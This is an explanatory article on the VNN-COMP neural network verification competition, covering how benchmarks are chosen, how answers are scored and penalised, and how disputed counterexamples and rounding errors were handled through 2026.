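# How VNN-COMP compares neural network verifiers: rules, scoring and cloud hardware

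## What does VNN-COMP test, and who chooses the problems?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between programs that try to prove statements about what a neural network will do. It began in 2020, and the organisers presented the results of the seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026. The programs, called verifiers or tools, come mostly from university research groups. Each verifier receives a trained network and a property the network should have, and must prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit.

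Proof matters because tests on sample inputs are weak evidence about a neural network. A change to an image that no person would notice can change the network's answer, and a network may pass thousands of tests without anyone finding such an input. Researchers had written many verifiers by 2020, and practitioners had trouble choosing among them. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives this difficulty as the reason for starting the competition. It adds that many papers introduce a new method and new test problems together, and that researchers may tune their own method to those problems more carefully than they tune its rivals.

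### The verification problem

A network N takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list of numbers N(x). A property of the network has two parts. The pre-condition describes the inputs that count, and the post-condition describes the outputs that are acceptable. The verifier has to settle whether this statement is true:

*For every x: if x meets the pre-condition, then N(x) meets the post-condition.*

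The most familiar case is the robustness of image classifiers. For a picture that the network correctly puts in class t, the pre-condition allows every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. The post-condition requires that class t still gets the highest score. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers and ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Even if each number could only go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, there would be about 3 to the power of 3,072 pictures to try, so a verifier has to reason about the whole set at once.

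Other properties concern control, such as those for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One requires that the network never rank a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

The competition files state the problem the other way round:

*There is an x that meets the pre-condition and for which N(x) violates the post-condition.*

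Such an x is a counterexample. The convention comes from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of values can satisfy a logical formula. In VNN-COMP results, SAT means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while UNSAT means that none exists and the property is proved. For the image above, the file defines a counterexample as an allowed picture on which at least one other class beats class t.

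The two statements are exact opposites, so the reversal loses nothing. A single concrete input is enough to prove SAT, and anyone can check it by running the network, but proving UNSAT requires an argument that covers every allowed input. Attack programs, which search for bad inputs, can therefore prove SAT but not UNSAT, because failing to find a bad input doesn't show that none exists.

### Instances, benchmarks and the calendar

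Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier paired with 100 different pictures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total for the 2026 edition. Benchmarks in the main track range from 12 to 1,080 instances, but each counts equally toward the final score. The subjects include power grids, malware detection, wear in aircraft parts and chatbots that handle medical questions. One benchmark uses a controller network with 275 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and another uses an image classifier with 138 million.

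Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the plan for the year on 21 February:

- 24 March: teams declare that they intend to take part
- 2 April: online meeting about the rules
- 1 May: organisers finalise the rules
- 8 May: deadline for new benchmarks
- 29 May: vote on the benchmarks
- 30 June: teams finalise their tools and the organisers start running them
- 24–25 July: results, at the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon

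The organisers postponed the tool deadline, and Ladner and colleagues report that eleven teams had submitted thirteen tools by mid-July. The organisers also moved the deadline in 2025, from 30 June to 14 July, according to that year's VNN-COMP website. Tool authors thus have about two months with the proposed benchmarks before submitting. The contest measures how well a verifier does on kinds of problem its developers have had time to study, and its results are weak evidence of how the verifier would do on unfamiliar kinds.

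### Time limits, seeds and tuning

Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the time limit for each instance. Since 2021, the limits within one benchmark have had to total six hours or less. A benchmark could have six instances of one hour each, for example, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each.

The six-hour cap excludes any proof that needs a full day of computing, however useful it might be to an engineer. ACAS Xu has ten properties. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 instances. When researchers first worked on these problems, a single one could take anything from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In VNN-COMP each instance gets 116 seconds, which keeps the total just under six hours. The chatbot benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each, which total exactly six hours.

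The organisers have not always enforced the cap. Ladner and colleagues list 15.0 hours for LinearizeNN, which concerns steering an aircraft on a taxiway, and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark. The extra time probably made little difference to the LinearizeNN results, since nine tools solved all 60 instances.

A second rule is meant to stop teams from searching for settings that happen to solve exactly the final instances. Proposers supply a script that draws instances at random from a starting number, the seed. In a benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components, for instance, the script picks points from a test dataset and builds properties around them. Teams develop their tools on one set of instances, and the organisers then use a new seed to produce the set that is scored. The organisers only encouraged such scripts in 2021 but made randomisation mandatory in 2022.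 The current VNN-COMP website still lists seed-based generation among the things a proposer should provide. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants chose their tool parameters before the final test sets became public.

The rules still allow teams to tune their tools to a benchmark as a whole. Modern verifiers combine several methods, each with many settings that can greatly affect performance. Brix and colleagues note that teams could tune for each benchmark openly and, in practice, for each network too, because a tool can recognise a network from its statistics. Teams differ in how much they tune. The developers of NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, say their tool runs without any tuning. The developers of NNV, at Vanderbilt University, say in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023),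 *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, that they used one approach for all benchmarks. In Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, they say they tailored their approach to each benchmark.

The seed therefore guards against memorised instances but does not prevent specialisation. For some benchmarks, it cannot prevent memorisation either. ACAS Xu had the same ten properties and 45 networks in 2025 and 2026, so the seed could not change anything substantial, and three tools solved all 186 instances in 2026. Brix and colleagues suggested drawing both networks and properties at random, so that developers would have to build tools that tune themselves. Three years later, the organisers still listed reducing tuning among their ideas for future editions.

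### From one proposal per team to a vote

The first edition was a friendly event with five benchmarks and no winner. Only one of the eight teams attempted all five. In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark, and in 2022 each could submit or endorse up to two. Endorsement let outsiders, such as companies, contribute a benchmark without entering a tool.

The 2023 edition had ten scored benchmarks and four unscored ones. In 2024 the organisers replaced this division with a regular track and an extended track, and the teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and into the extended track if fewer than half but at least one do. The organisers score both tracks, but the published ranking of the tools is based on the regular track.

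| Year | Scored benchmarks | Unscored |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 12 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 |
| 2024 | 12 regular, 8 extended | 0 |
| 2025 | 16 regular, 9 extended | 0 |
| 2026 | 24 regular, 6 extended | 0 |

The vote sorts benchmarks into the regular and extended tracks, and no benchmark has yet failed it. Every proposal in all three years received at least one vote, and the rule doesn't prevent a team from voting for its own proposal. However, a benchmark needs broad support to enter the regular track. That track grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks in 2026, but seven of the eight additions had been in the extended track the year before. The eighth was a new set of hard instances from image classifiers trained for robustness.

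### VNN-LIB 2.0

Since 2021, every benchmark has used two standard file formats. ONNX, a general exchange format for trained networks, stores the network, and VNN-LIB stores the property. VNN-LIB 1.0 borrowed part of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. Ladner and colleagues describe two weaknesses of version 1.0. It had no well-defined syntax or shared parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools differed slightly in which files they accepted. It also could not express some properties that people wanted to check, including any that involve two networks or the same network applied to two inputs. Monotonicity, which requires a larger input to produce a larger output, is naturally expressed by comparing the same network's outputs on two inputs.

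Proposers worked around the limits of VNN-LIB by altering the networks, so verifiers have to analyse more unusual networks than an engineer would deploy. In LinearizeNN, the acceptable output depends on the input. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input into the output. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines to express its physical constraints. VNN-LIB had neither, so the proposers built the calculation into the network.

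VNN-LIB 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types. It allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property, and its developers released parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. Proposers adopted it quickly. All 24 regular benchmarks came in both the old version and version 2.0, and four of the six extended benchmarks came in version 2.0 only. Tools could read most of the new files and used the old version when a file contained something unfamiliar. Far fewer tools could handle the four benchmarks that had no old version, with between two and five of the thirteen scoring any points on each. The organisers want to move entirely to version 2.0 in the next edition.

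Five benchmarks were new in 2026. After the vote, the one with a version 1.0 file entered the regular track, and the four without one went to the extended track. Five cases are not many, but they suggest that teams vote for problems their tools can already read. If so, the vote slows the entry of new kinds of property into the regular track, which decides the rankings.

### Competitors as authors of the problems

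Teams that enter tools may also propose benchmarks, and only they can vote. A team could in principle propose problems that suit its own verifier. The obvious case to examine is alpha-beta-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021 and whose current team is at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25 scored benchmarks in 2025, based on the proposers that Kaulen and colleagues name. The count is approximate because ACAS Xu has no named proposer and three other benchmarks have no description. It could also be eight if MetaRoom is included, because its proposers include Linyi Li, who co-led the alpha-beta-CROWN team in 2023. Other competitors also propose benchmarks. In 2026, people with a tool in the contest proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and some of them, such as Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University,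 were also organisers.

The alpha-beta-CROWN team also used its own method to filter three of its image benchmarks (CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and ViT). It removed the instances that CROWN, the basic technique behind the tool, could prove. CROWN computes upper and lower bounds on the values that each layer of a network can produce, and it proves a property if the bounds on the output exclude a wrong answer. The full tool tightens these bounds and splits difficult problems into cases. For ViT, the team also removed the instances in which a strong attack found a counterexample.

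The team says in its description of CIFAR100 that the purpose is to make the benchmark more challenging. This fits the general advice of Brix and colleagues to choose problems that are neither so hard that no tool solves any nor so easy that every tool solves all of them. The 2026 results show why this is necessary. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and one improved version of it. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances on a malware benchmark, one fewer than the winner, so that benchmark barely separates the tools any more. It found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR100 and 35 on TinyImageNet but proved no properties on either.

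It is hard to say whom the filter favours. By removing instances that basic CROWN proves at once, the alpha-beta-CROWN team gave up easy points. But refinements of CROWN help on the instances that remain, and those refinements are the team's speciality. A rival with a different method may have lost instances it could also have solved, and the remaining ones may be no easier for it.

Outsiders can do something to correct the balance. In 2025, according to its website, VNN-COMP invited proposals from anyone with networks and properties to share, with or without a tool, and gave each tool team one vote. That year the vote put three of the team's seven benchmarks in the extended track. In 2026 all seven were in the regular track, where they made up 29 per cent of the benchmarks.

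In 2026, at least, the alpha-beta-CROWN team did not win by writing its own problems. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and alpha-beta-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 regular benchmarks that other people proposed. It lost points only on SoundnessBench, TinyImageNet and ViT, which were among the seven its own team proposed. Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook that came second overall, collected about 646 points on those seven, against 644 for alpha-beta-CROWN. Without those seven benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN's overall lead would have grown from 65 points to 67.

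Who proposes a benchmark can still matter in a way that such a recount misses. The ViT benchmark came out of the team's own research on verifying networks with more complicated operations, so the team already had a method when its rivals first saw the problem. Once a benchmark like that is in the competition, every other team has a reason to work on it, so a group that proposes seven of them strongly influences what the field tries to solve next.

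## How do answers become points and a ranking?

VNN-COMP scores each instance separately. Ladner and colleagues give these rules for 2026:

- correct proof that the property holds (UNSAT): 10 points
- valid counterexample (SAT): 10 points
- wrong answer: −150 points
- timeout, crash or "unknown": 0 points

A tool earns 10 points whether it answers after one second or just before the time limit, and whether it gives a counterexample that any simple search would find or a proof that takes minutes to compute. Earlier editions scored speed and easy counterexamples differently.

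### From points to a total

The organisers add up a tool's points on each benchmark and compare the sum with that of the best tool there:

*benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points on the benchmark) / (the most points any tool earned on it)*

The best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A tool's benchmark scores add up to its total, which determines its rank. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN won with 2,344.0, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, with 1,813.6.

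Suppose a benchmark has 100 instances and two tools enter. Tool A solves 80 and gives no answer on the rest, which earns it 800 points. Tool B solves 90, gives wrong answers on 2 and gives no answer on 8, which earns it 900 − 300 = 600 points. A gets a benchmark score of 100 and B gets 75, although B solved ten more instances. Under the 2022 penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, B would have had 700 points and a benchmark score of 87.5.

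Because the penalty is a fixed number of points, it matters more on small benchmarks. Solving all 1,080 safeNLP instances correctly earns 10,800 points, so one error lowers a tool's benchmark score by about 1.4 points if the best tool has a perfect result. The smallest regular benchmark in 2026 had 12 instances, so a tool could earn at most 120 points on it, which is less than the penalty for a single error.

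Scores seem to have a lower limit of zero, although the rules don't mention one. Agate, an unfinished tool by the independent developer David Shriver, gave 254 right and 955 wrong answers in 2026. Under the rules, it would have scored −140,710 points, but its published total is 0. The limit seems to apply to each benchmark separately. In 2025 the organisers calculated all scores twice, once with a strict test for counterexamples and once with a more lenient one. Kaulen and colleagues report that SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, had 55 wrong answers under the strict test and 437 under the lenient one, but its total fell only from 593.3 to 529.0. Without a limit on each benchmark, the additional errors would have lowered its total by more than 200 points.

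With a limit of this kind, a tool loses fewer points when its errors fall on the same benchmark. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, which carry 14,100 penalty points, and earned 26,370 points for its right answers. It still came fourth, with a score of 1,725.5, probably because most of the errors fell on a few benchmarks and a tool cannot lose more than its whole score on each. It would have lost far more points if the errors had been spread evenly over all its benchmarks.

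### When guessing pays

A tool that cannot settle an instance could still guess. If the guess is right with probability p, the expected gain in points is:

*10p − 150(1 − p)*

This is positive only if p is greater than 15/16, or 93.75 per cent. With the old penalty of 100, the threshold was 10/11, or 90.9 per cent.

The small difference between the two thresholds can determine whether guessing gains or loses points. On the regular track in 2026, the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool, found 1,007 counterexamples. A tool could find 1,007 of the winner's counterexamples and then answer UNSAT on the other 2,157 instances that the winner solved, without trying to prove anything. It would be right on 1,982 of them, or about 92 per cent. Each guess would gain about one point on average under the 2022 penalty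 and lose about three under the present one. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the instances that alpha-beta-CROWN could not solve, and the share of counterexamples varies between benchmarks.

The calculation also assumes that the organisers catch every wrong answer. An undetected wrong answer earns 10 points, just as a right one does, so answering raises the expected score if the chance of being caught giving a wrong answer is below 1/16.

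If scores cannot fall below zero, the deterrent is even weaker for a tool with no points on a benchmark. A wrong answer cannot lower its score there, so even a wild guess has a positive expected value. The team risks only embarrassment, since the organisers publish each tool's number of wrong answers.

### How the rules changed

| Year | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Speed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
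| 2020 | no points or ranking | no penalty | none |
| 2021 | 10, or 1 for an easily found counterexample | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second |
| 2022 | 10 | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second |
| 2023–2026 | 10 | −150 | none |

The formulas for the benchmark score and the total have stayed the same since 2021.

The one-point rule lasted a single year. It applied when random tests or a simple attack had already found a counterexample, and a tool got the full 10 points only for counterexamples that these methods had missed (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). This left few points for tools that search for counterexamples and never attempt a proof. One of them, DNNF from the University of Virginia, came last of the twelve tools in 2021, with a total of 24.3.

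From 2022 every valid counterexample was worth 10 points. That year CGDTest, which also only searches for counterexamples, came fifth of eleven. The benchmarks and the competing tools had changed too, so the new rule may explain only part of the difference. But points do seem easier to earn from counterexamples than from proofs. In 2026 SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs.

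The speed bonus went to the two fastest tools on each solved instance. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers discounted tiny differences by counting any time below one second as one second and treating times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal. Several tools could therefore receive the full bonus on the same instance.

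Bak and colleagues list the scores for one ACAS Xu instance from 2021. The tool nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and got 12 points. Venus took 10.5 seconds and got 11. alpha-beta-CROWN took 64.8 seconds, ten times as long as nnenum, and got 10.

The bonus could account for a sixth of a tool's benchmark score. If three tools solved every instance and one was always the fastest, that tool earned 12 points per instance and the slowest earned 10, so the slowest got a benchmark score of 83.3. Under today's rules, all three would get 100. The nine tools that solved all of LinearizeNN in 2026 are therefore tied on that benchmark.

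The organisers note the end of the bonus and the higher penalty in their reports but don't explain either. They may have dropped the bonus because it depended on subtracting each tool's startup time. Brix and colleagues call the measurement of that time flawed and noisy, and say that startup can make up most of the running time on easy instances.

Speed now matters only because each instance has a time limit. Brix and colleagues point out that, with separate limits, a tool does best to keep trying until time runs out, since giving up early earns nothing. An engineer with thousands of properties to check might prefer a tool that quickly recognises the ones it can't solve and moves on. Brix and colleagues suggested one time limit for a whole benchmark, which would reward such a tool, but the 2026 rules still set a limit for each instance.

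### Equal weight for every benchmark

Since every benchmark contributes at most 100 points, an instance in a small benchmark is worth more than an instance in a large one. If the best tool solves every instance, each is worth 8.3 points in a 12-instance benchmark and 0.09 points in safeNLP. A tool can therefore gain more by solving a few instances of a new kind than by solving hundreds more of a familiar kind.

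Two pairs of tools show the effect. The organisers detected no wrong answers from any of them under the official criteria.

| Year | Tool | Benchmarks entered | Instances solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | NNV | 15 | 1,101 | 796.4 |
| 2025 | nnenum | 11 | 1,596 | 740.3 |
| 2026 | NNV | 19 | 1,991 | 1,149.5 |
| 2026 | Bright | 11 | 2,048 | 1,000.5 |

A verifier can average more points per benchmark than another and still rank below it. In 2025, nnenum solved 495 more instances than NNV and averaged about 67 points on the benchmarks it entered, compared with 53 for NNV, but finished one place behind it. The two swapped places under the more lenient test. The gap in averages was wider in 2026, when Bright, from the University of Kent, averaged 91 points per benchmark and came seventh, while NNV averaged about 60 and came fifth.

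A specialised tool can earn only a small share of the total points. FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, works only on two-level lattice networks, whose structure allows fast verification. In 2022 it could enter only one of the twelve scored benchmarks, so it could earn at most 100 of a possible 1,200 points. It came ninth of eleven, but that rank is almost no guide to how well it handles the networks it was made for.

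The organisers recognise this bias towards tools that support all benchmarks. Brix and colleagues consider it a useful incentive to develop methods that transfer easily to new problems, but they worry that the amount of work may deter new teams. In 2021 teams registered 15 tools and submitted 13, while in 2022 they registered 18 and submitted only 11. Brix and colleagues suggest that many teams may have felt unable to invest the effort needed to support the file formats and so many benchmarks. They advise newcomers to begin with the types of network that appear in many benchmarks, and they encourage developers of specialised tools to propose a benchmark that shows what their tool can do.

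The number of ranked tools rose from seven in 2025 to thirteen in 2026, even though the regular track grew by about half. There is no sign in these figures that a larger set of benchmarks keeps teams away, but they don't include teams that considered entering and decided against it.

A tool's score also depends on its rivals' results, because the formula divides by the best result. In 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN had the same number of correct answers under both tests for counterexamples, and no detected errors under either. Its total was still higher under the lenient test (1,600.0) than under the strict one (1,566.9), because rivals lost points.

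A new entrant can reverse the order of two other tools even if their results stay the same. Suppose tool C solves 10 instances on one benchmark and 40 on another, while tool D solves 5 and 70. C leads with 157.1 points to D's 150. If a third tool then enters only the first benchmark and solves 100 instances, C's total drops to 67.1 and D's to 105, which puts D ahead.

### Comparison with SV-COMP

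The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) is a similar and much larger contest for tools that check ordinary computer programs, mostly in the language C. The 2026 edition had 36,402 problems in C alone. Its points, which Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, say have been in use since 2021, distinguish between proofs and alarms:

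| Answer | VNN-COMP | SV-COMP |
|---|---|---|
| correct proof that the property holds | +10 | +2 |
| correct report of a violation | +10 | +1 |
| claim that the property holds when it does not (missed bug) | −150 | −32 |
| claim of a violation when the property holds (false alarm) | −150 | −16 |

In SV-COMP, one error cancels 16 correct answers of the same kind, so a guess raises the expected score only if its probability of being right is above 16/17, or 94.1 per cent. This is almost the same threshold as in VNN-COMP since 2023. The two contests differ more in how they value the two kinds of answer. SV-COMP gives a proof twice the points of a found bug, and it punishes a missed bug twice as heavily as a false alarm. This is reasonable because an engineer can investigate a false alarm, but software with a missed bug may go into use certified as safe. VNN-COMP gives no extra points for proofs,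 although SuperSimple's results suggest that they are harder to produce than counterexamples.

SV-COMP also publishes separate rankings that count only proofs or only reports of violations. A tool that specializes in finding bugs can do well in the violations ranking, which has no equivalent in VNN-COMP.

SV-COMP and VNN-COMP both stop large groups of problems from dominating the result, but in different ways. SV-COMP divides a tool's points in each category by the number of problems in it, so the results of other tools have no effect. *SV-COMP 2025*, a set of slides (Beyer and Strejček, 2025), lists as a principle that a tool's score should be computable without looking at any other tool. VNN-COMP's formula doesn't follow this principle, but it gives teams more reason to work on very hard problems. If the best tool solves 2 of 100 instances without an error, it gets the full 100 points for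 that benchmark. Under SV-COMP's method, those two answers would add very little to its total.

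## How is an answer judged wrong?

The organisers need to know the right answer to penalise a wrong one, but for most instances nobody knows it. A proposer can train a network and specify a property without knowing whether it holds.

A SAT answer comes with a counterexample that the organisers can check, but an UNSAT answer comes with no supporting evidence. The organisers can refute an UNSAT answer only with a counterexample, which in practice has to come from another tool.

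### From majority vote to burden of proof

In 2021 the organisers settled disagreements between tools by majority vote. This is a poor method because one valid counterexample proves that a property fails, however many tools report that it holds. Several tools may also make the same mistake, since some share methods and even code. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN, which won, and SuperSimple, a minimal tool, both build on the same software library.

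Since 2022, if tools disagree, the organisers have accepted the SAT answer only if it comes with a valid counterexample. Otherwise they count it as wrong and the UNSAT answer as right.

A counterexample file should contain an input and the network's output for it. In 2023 some files had no output, or one that differed from what ONNX Runtime computed when the organisers ran the network. The rules were ambiguous about such files. According to Brix and colleagues' report on that edition, the organisers ignored all submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. They also published an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs. Ignoring the submitted outputs seems reasonable, since the input alone determines whether the property fails. Later editions have kept the rule.

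### False proofs that nobody catches

A false UNSAT answer still earns 10 points if no tool finds a counterexample. Brix and colleagues credit the alpha-beta-CROWN team with discovering one such error in 2023 in Marabou, a verifier from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford that finished second that year. The error affected the ViT benchmark, which uses vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network. Marabou passed these problems to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected. When Marabou entered again in 2024, its list of benchmarks no longer included ViT, according to Brix and colleagues.

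The authors of the ViT benchmark warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, since their filter removed most instances with counterexamples.

In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, answered UNSAT on all 200 ViT instances and got full points for every one. alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of them, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. On CIFAR100, ACT proved only 35 instances to alpha-beta-CROWN's 127, and it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. ACT may have a method that works unusually well on vision transformers, or some of its 200 answers may be false. The rules provide no way to tell these cases apart. ACT's result still lowered alpha-beta-CROWN's ViT score to 61.5, which accounts for more than two-thirds of all the points the winner lost in the regular track.

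### Benchmarks with known answers

Two benchmarks address this problem with instances whose answers their authors know in advance.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from 100 random logical formulas, 50 of which are satisfiable. Each formula becomes a small network with one input between 0 (false) and 1 (true) for every variable. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second rises above 0 if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

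SoundnessBench, from the alpha-beta-CROWN team, contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find. Standard attacks, which start from an allowed input and repeatedly change it to bring the network closer to a wrong output, should miss them. SuperSimple relies on such an attack and found none in 2026, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. All 50 instances in the 2025 version had a counterexample, and the team noted that any UNSAT answer probably meant a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances, including some whose properties hold.

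The competition does not yet use the known answers for scoring, which Ladner and colleagues still list as something to explore. This makes little difference on SAT ReLU, because several tools find all 50 counterexamples and so expose every false UNSAT answer. But it had a large effect on SoundnessBench in 2025, when the organisers had to decide how to treat counterexamples affected by rounding.

### The rounding dispute of 2025

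Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can change the final answer. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000, it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds up to 1001. Running a neural network involves thousands or millions of additions, and different processors may carry them out in different orders.

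The organisers presented the 2025 results in July. While later preparing the report, they found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants about the problem on 19 November and announced that there would be two sets of results. For the official ranking, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it. The alternative ranking allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

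| Tool | Wrong answers, strict test | Total, strict test | Wrong answers, lenient test | Total, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 1,430.2 | 17 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1,228.4 | 2 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 987.2 | 20 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 796.4 | 19 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 593.3 | 437 | 529.0 |

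A more lenient test accepts more counterexamples, so more UNSAT answers count as wrong. The total number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495. Only NNV and nnenum changed places, because of a single benchmark, CIFAR100. NNV answered UNSAT on 190 of its 200 instances and had the best score there under the strict test. Under the lenient test, 19 of those answers counted as wrong, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

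In the detailed results in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, every tool has the same number of correct SAT answers in both rankings. A counterexample that failed the strict test therefore still earned its tool 10 points, but it did not count against tools that had answered UNSAT. On CIFAR100, the organisers credited alpha-beta-CROWN with 29 counterexamples and NNV with 190 proofs. These total 219, but the benchmark has only 200 instances, so both tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 of them.

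In the official ranking for SoundnessBench, the organisers counted 30 UNSAT answers as correct, 12 from NeuralSAT and 18 from CORA, although the benchmark's authors knew they were false. Under the lenient test all 30 counted as wrong, and both tools scored 0 on the benchmark.

The lenient test could be unfair in the other direction. On MetaRoom, a benchmark about small camera movements, two of PyRAT's UNSAT answers were counted as wrong under this test, and its score fell from 100 to 68.7. But an input that violates a property only when a tolerance is allowed does not show that the exact property fails, so PyRAT may have been right about the problem as written in the file.

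### SobolBox and the limit at zero

The choice of test can matter a lot for a tool like SobolBox, which runs the network on evenly spread sample inputs and then searches around the most extreme results for even higher or lower outputs. If no violation lies within the range of outputs it has found, it may answer UNSAT. This is not a proof, because the true range can be wider, and SobolBox's developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

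In the official 2025 ranking, SobolBox nevertheless had 1,122 correct UNSAT answers, more than any tool except alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Of these, 795 were on safeNLP, the chatbot benchmark, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 433 properties and found counterexamples for the other 647 instances. Most of those counterexamples evidently failed the strict test. Under the lenient test, SobolBox's wrong answers on safeNLP rose from 21 to 403, which accounts for the whole increase in its total number of wrong answers.

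The safeNLP results also confirm that benchmark scores cannot fall below zero, as the overall totals suggested. With the lenient test, SobolBox had −54,170 points on safeNLP and a benchmark score of 0. Without the limit, it would have scored about −502. Its 628 right answers earned 6,280 points. At a penalty of 150 points each, 42 errors were enough to cancel those points, so the other 361 errors did not lower its score.

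SobolBox thus lost only 64 points in total from the 382 additional errors on safeNLP. It lost more from its two wrong answers in 2026. Both were on cGAN, an image-generation benchmark with 21 instances, where they cancelled 19 right answers worth 95 points.

### The 2026 rule

Ladner and colleagues explain why a tolerance on the whole specification is a problem: it changes the question. A property that holds for the stated inputs may fail once slightly different inputs count as allowed, so one tool can prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. The 2026 check therefore has three steps:

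1. The submitted input must meet the original input constraints exactly.
2. The organisers run the network on this input with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, on the processor of the machine type that the team chose.
3. They compare the resulting output with the original output constraints.

If the counterexample's output meets the constraints exactly, the SAT answer is correct and any UNSAT answer on the same instance is wrong. If the output misses the constraints by no more than 0.0001, the SAT answer earns 10 points but has no effect on UNSAT answers. If the output misses by more than that, or the input is outside the allowed range, the SAT answer is wrong and receives the usual penalty.

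Suppose a property requires an image classifier to give the correct class a higher score than a rival class. Tool A submits an image as a counterexample and tool B answers UNSAT. No other tool finds a counterexample. Everything then depends on the rival's score minus the correct class's score, as ONNX Runtime computes it:

| Difference | Tool A (SAT) | Tool B (UNSAT) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.00002 | +10 | −150 |
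| −0.00003 | +10 | +10 |
| −0.00050 | −150 | +10 |

In the middle row, A and B cannot both be right, but both get full points. ONNX Runtime puts the correct class ahead by 0.00003, so by its calculation the image is not a counterexample. A's calculation may have put the rival class slightly ahead, and exact arithmetic might give the same result. The organisers don't know which tool is right, and they would rather award points for one wrong answer than penalise a team for a rounding difference.

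The organisers acknowledge that this is a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds its results, whereas many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. Small details in how the network runs may still move a counterexample very close to the boundary from one row of the table to another. Fixing the software versions makes the decision reproducible, but it still depends on the software. The effect of a fixed tolerance also depends on the network, since 0.0001 is tiny if scores typically differ by whole units but not if they differ by thousandths.

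### Wrong answers in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report wrong answers from eight of the thirteen tools in the regular track. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had none.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
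| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a benchmark of distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

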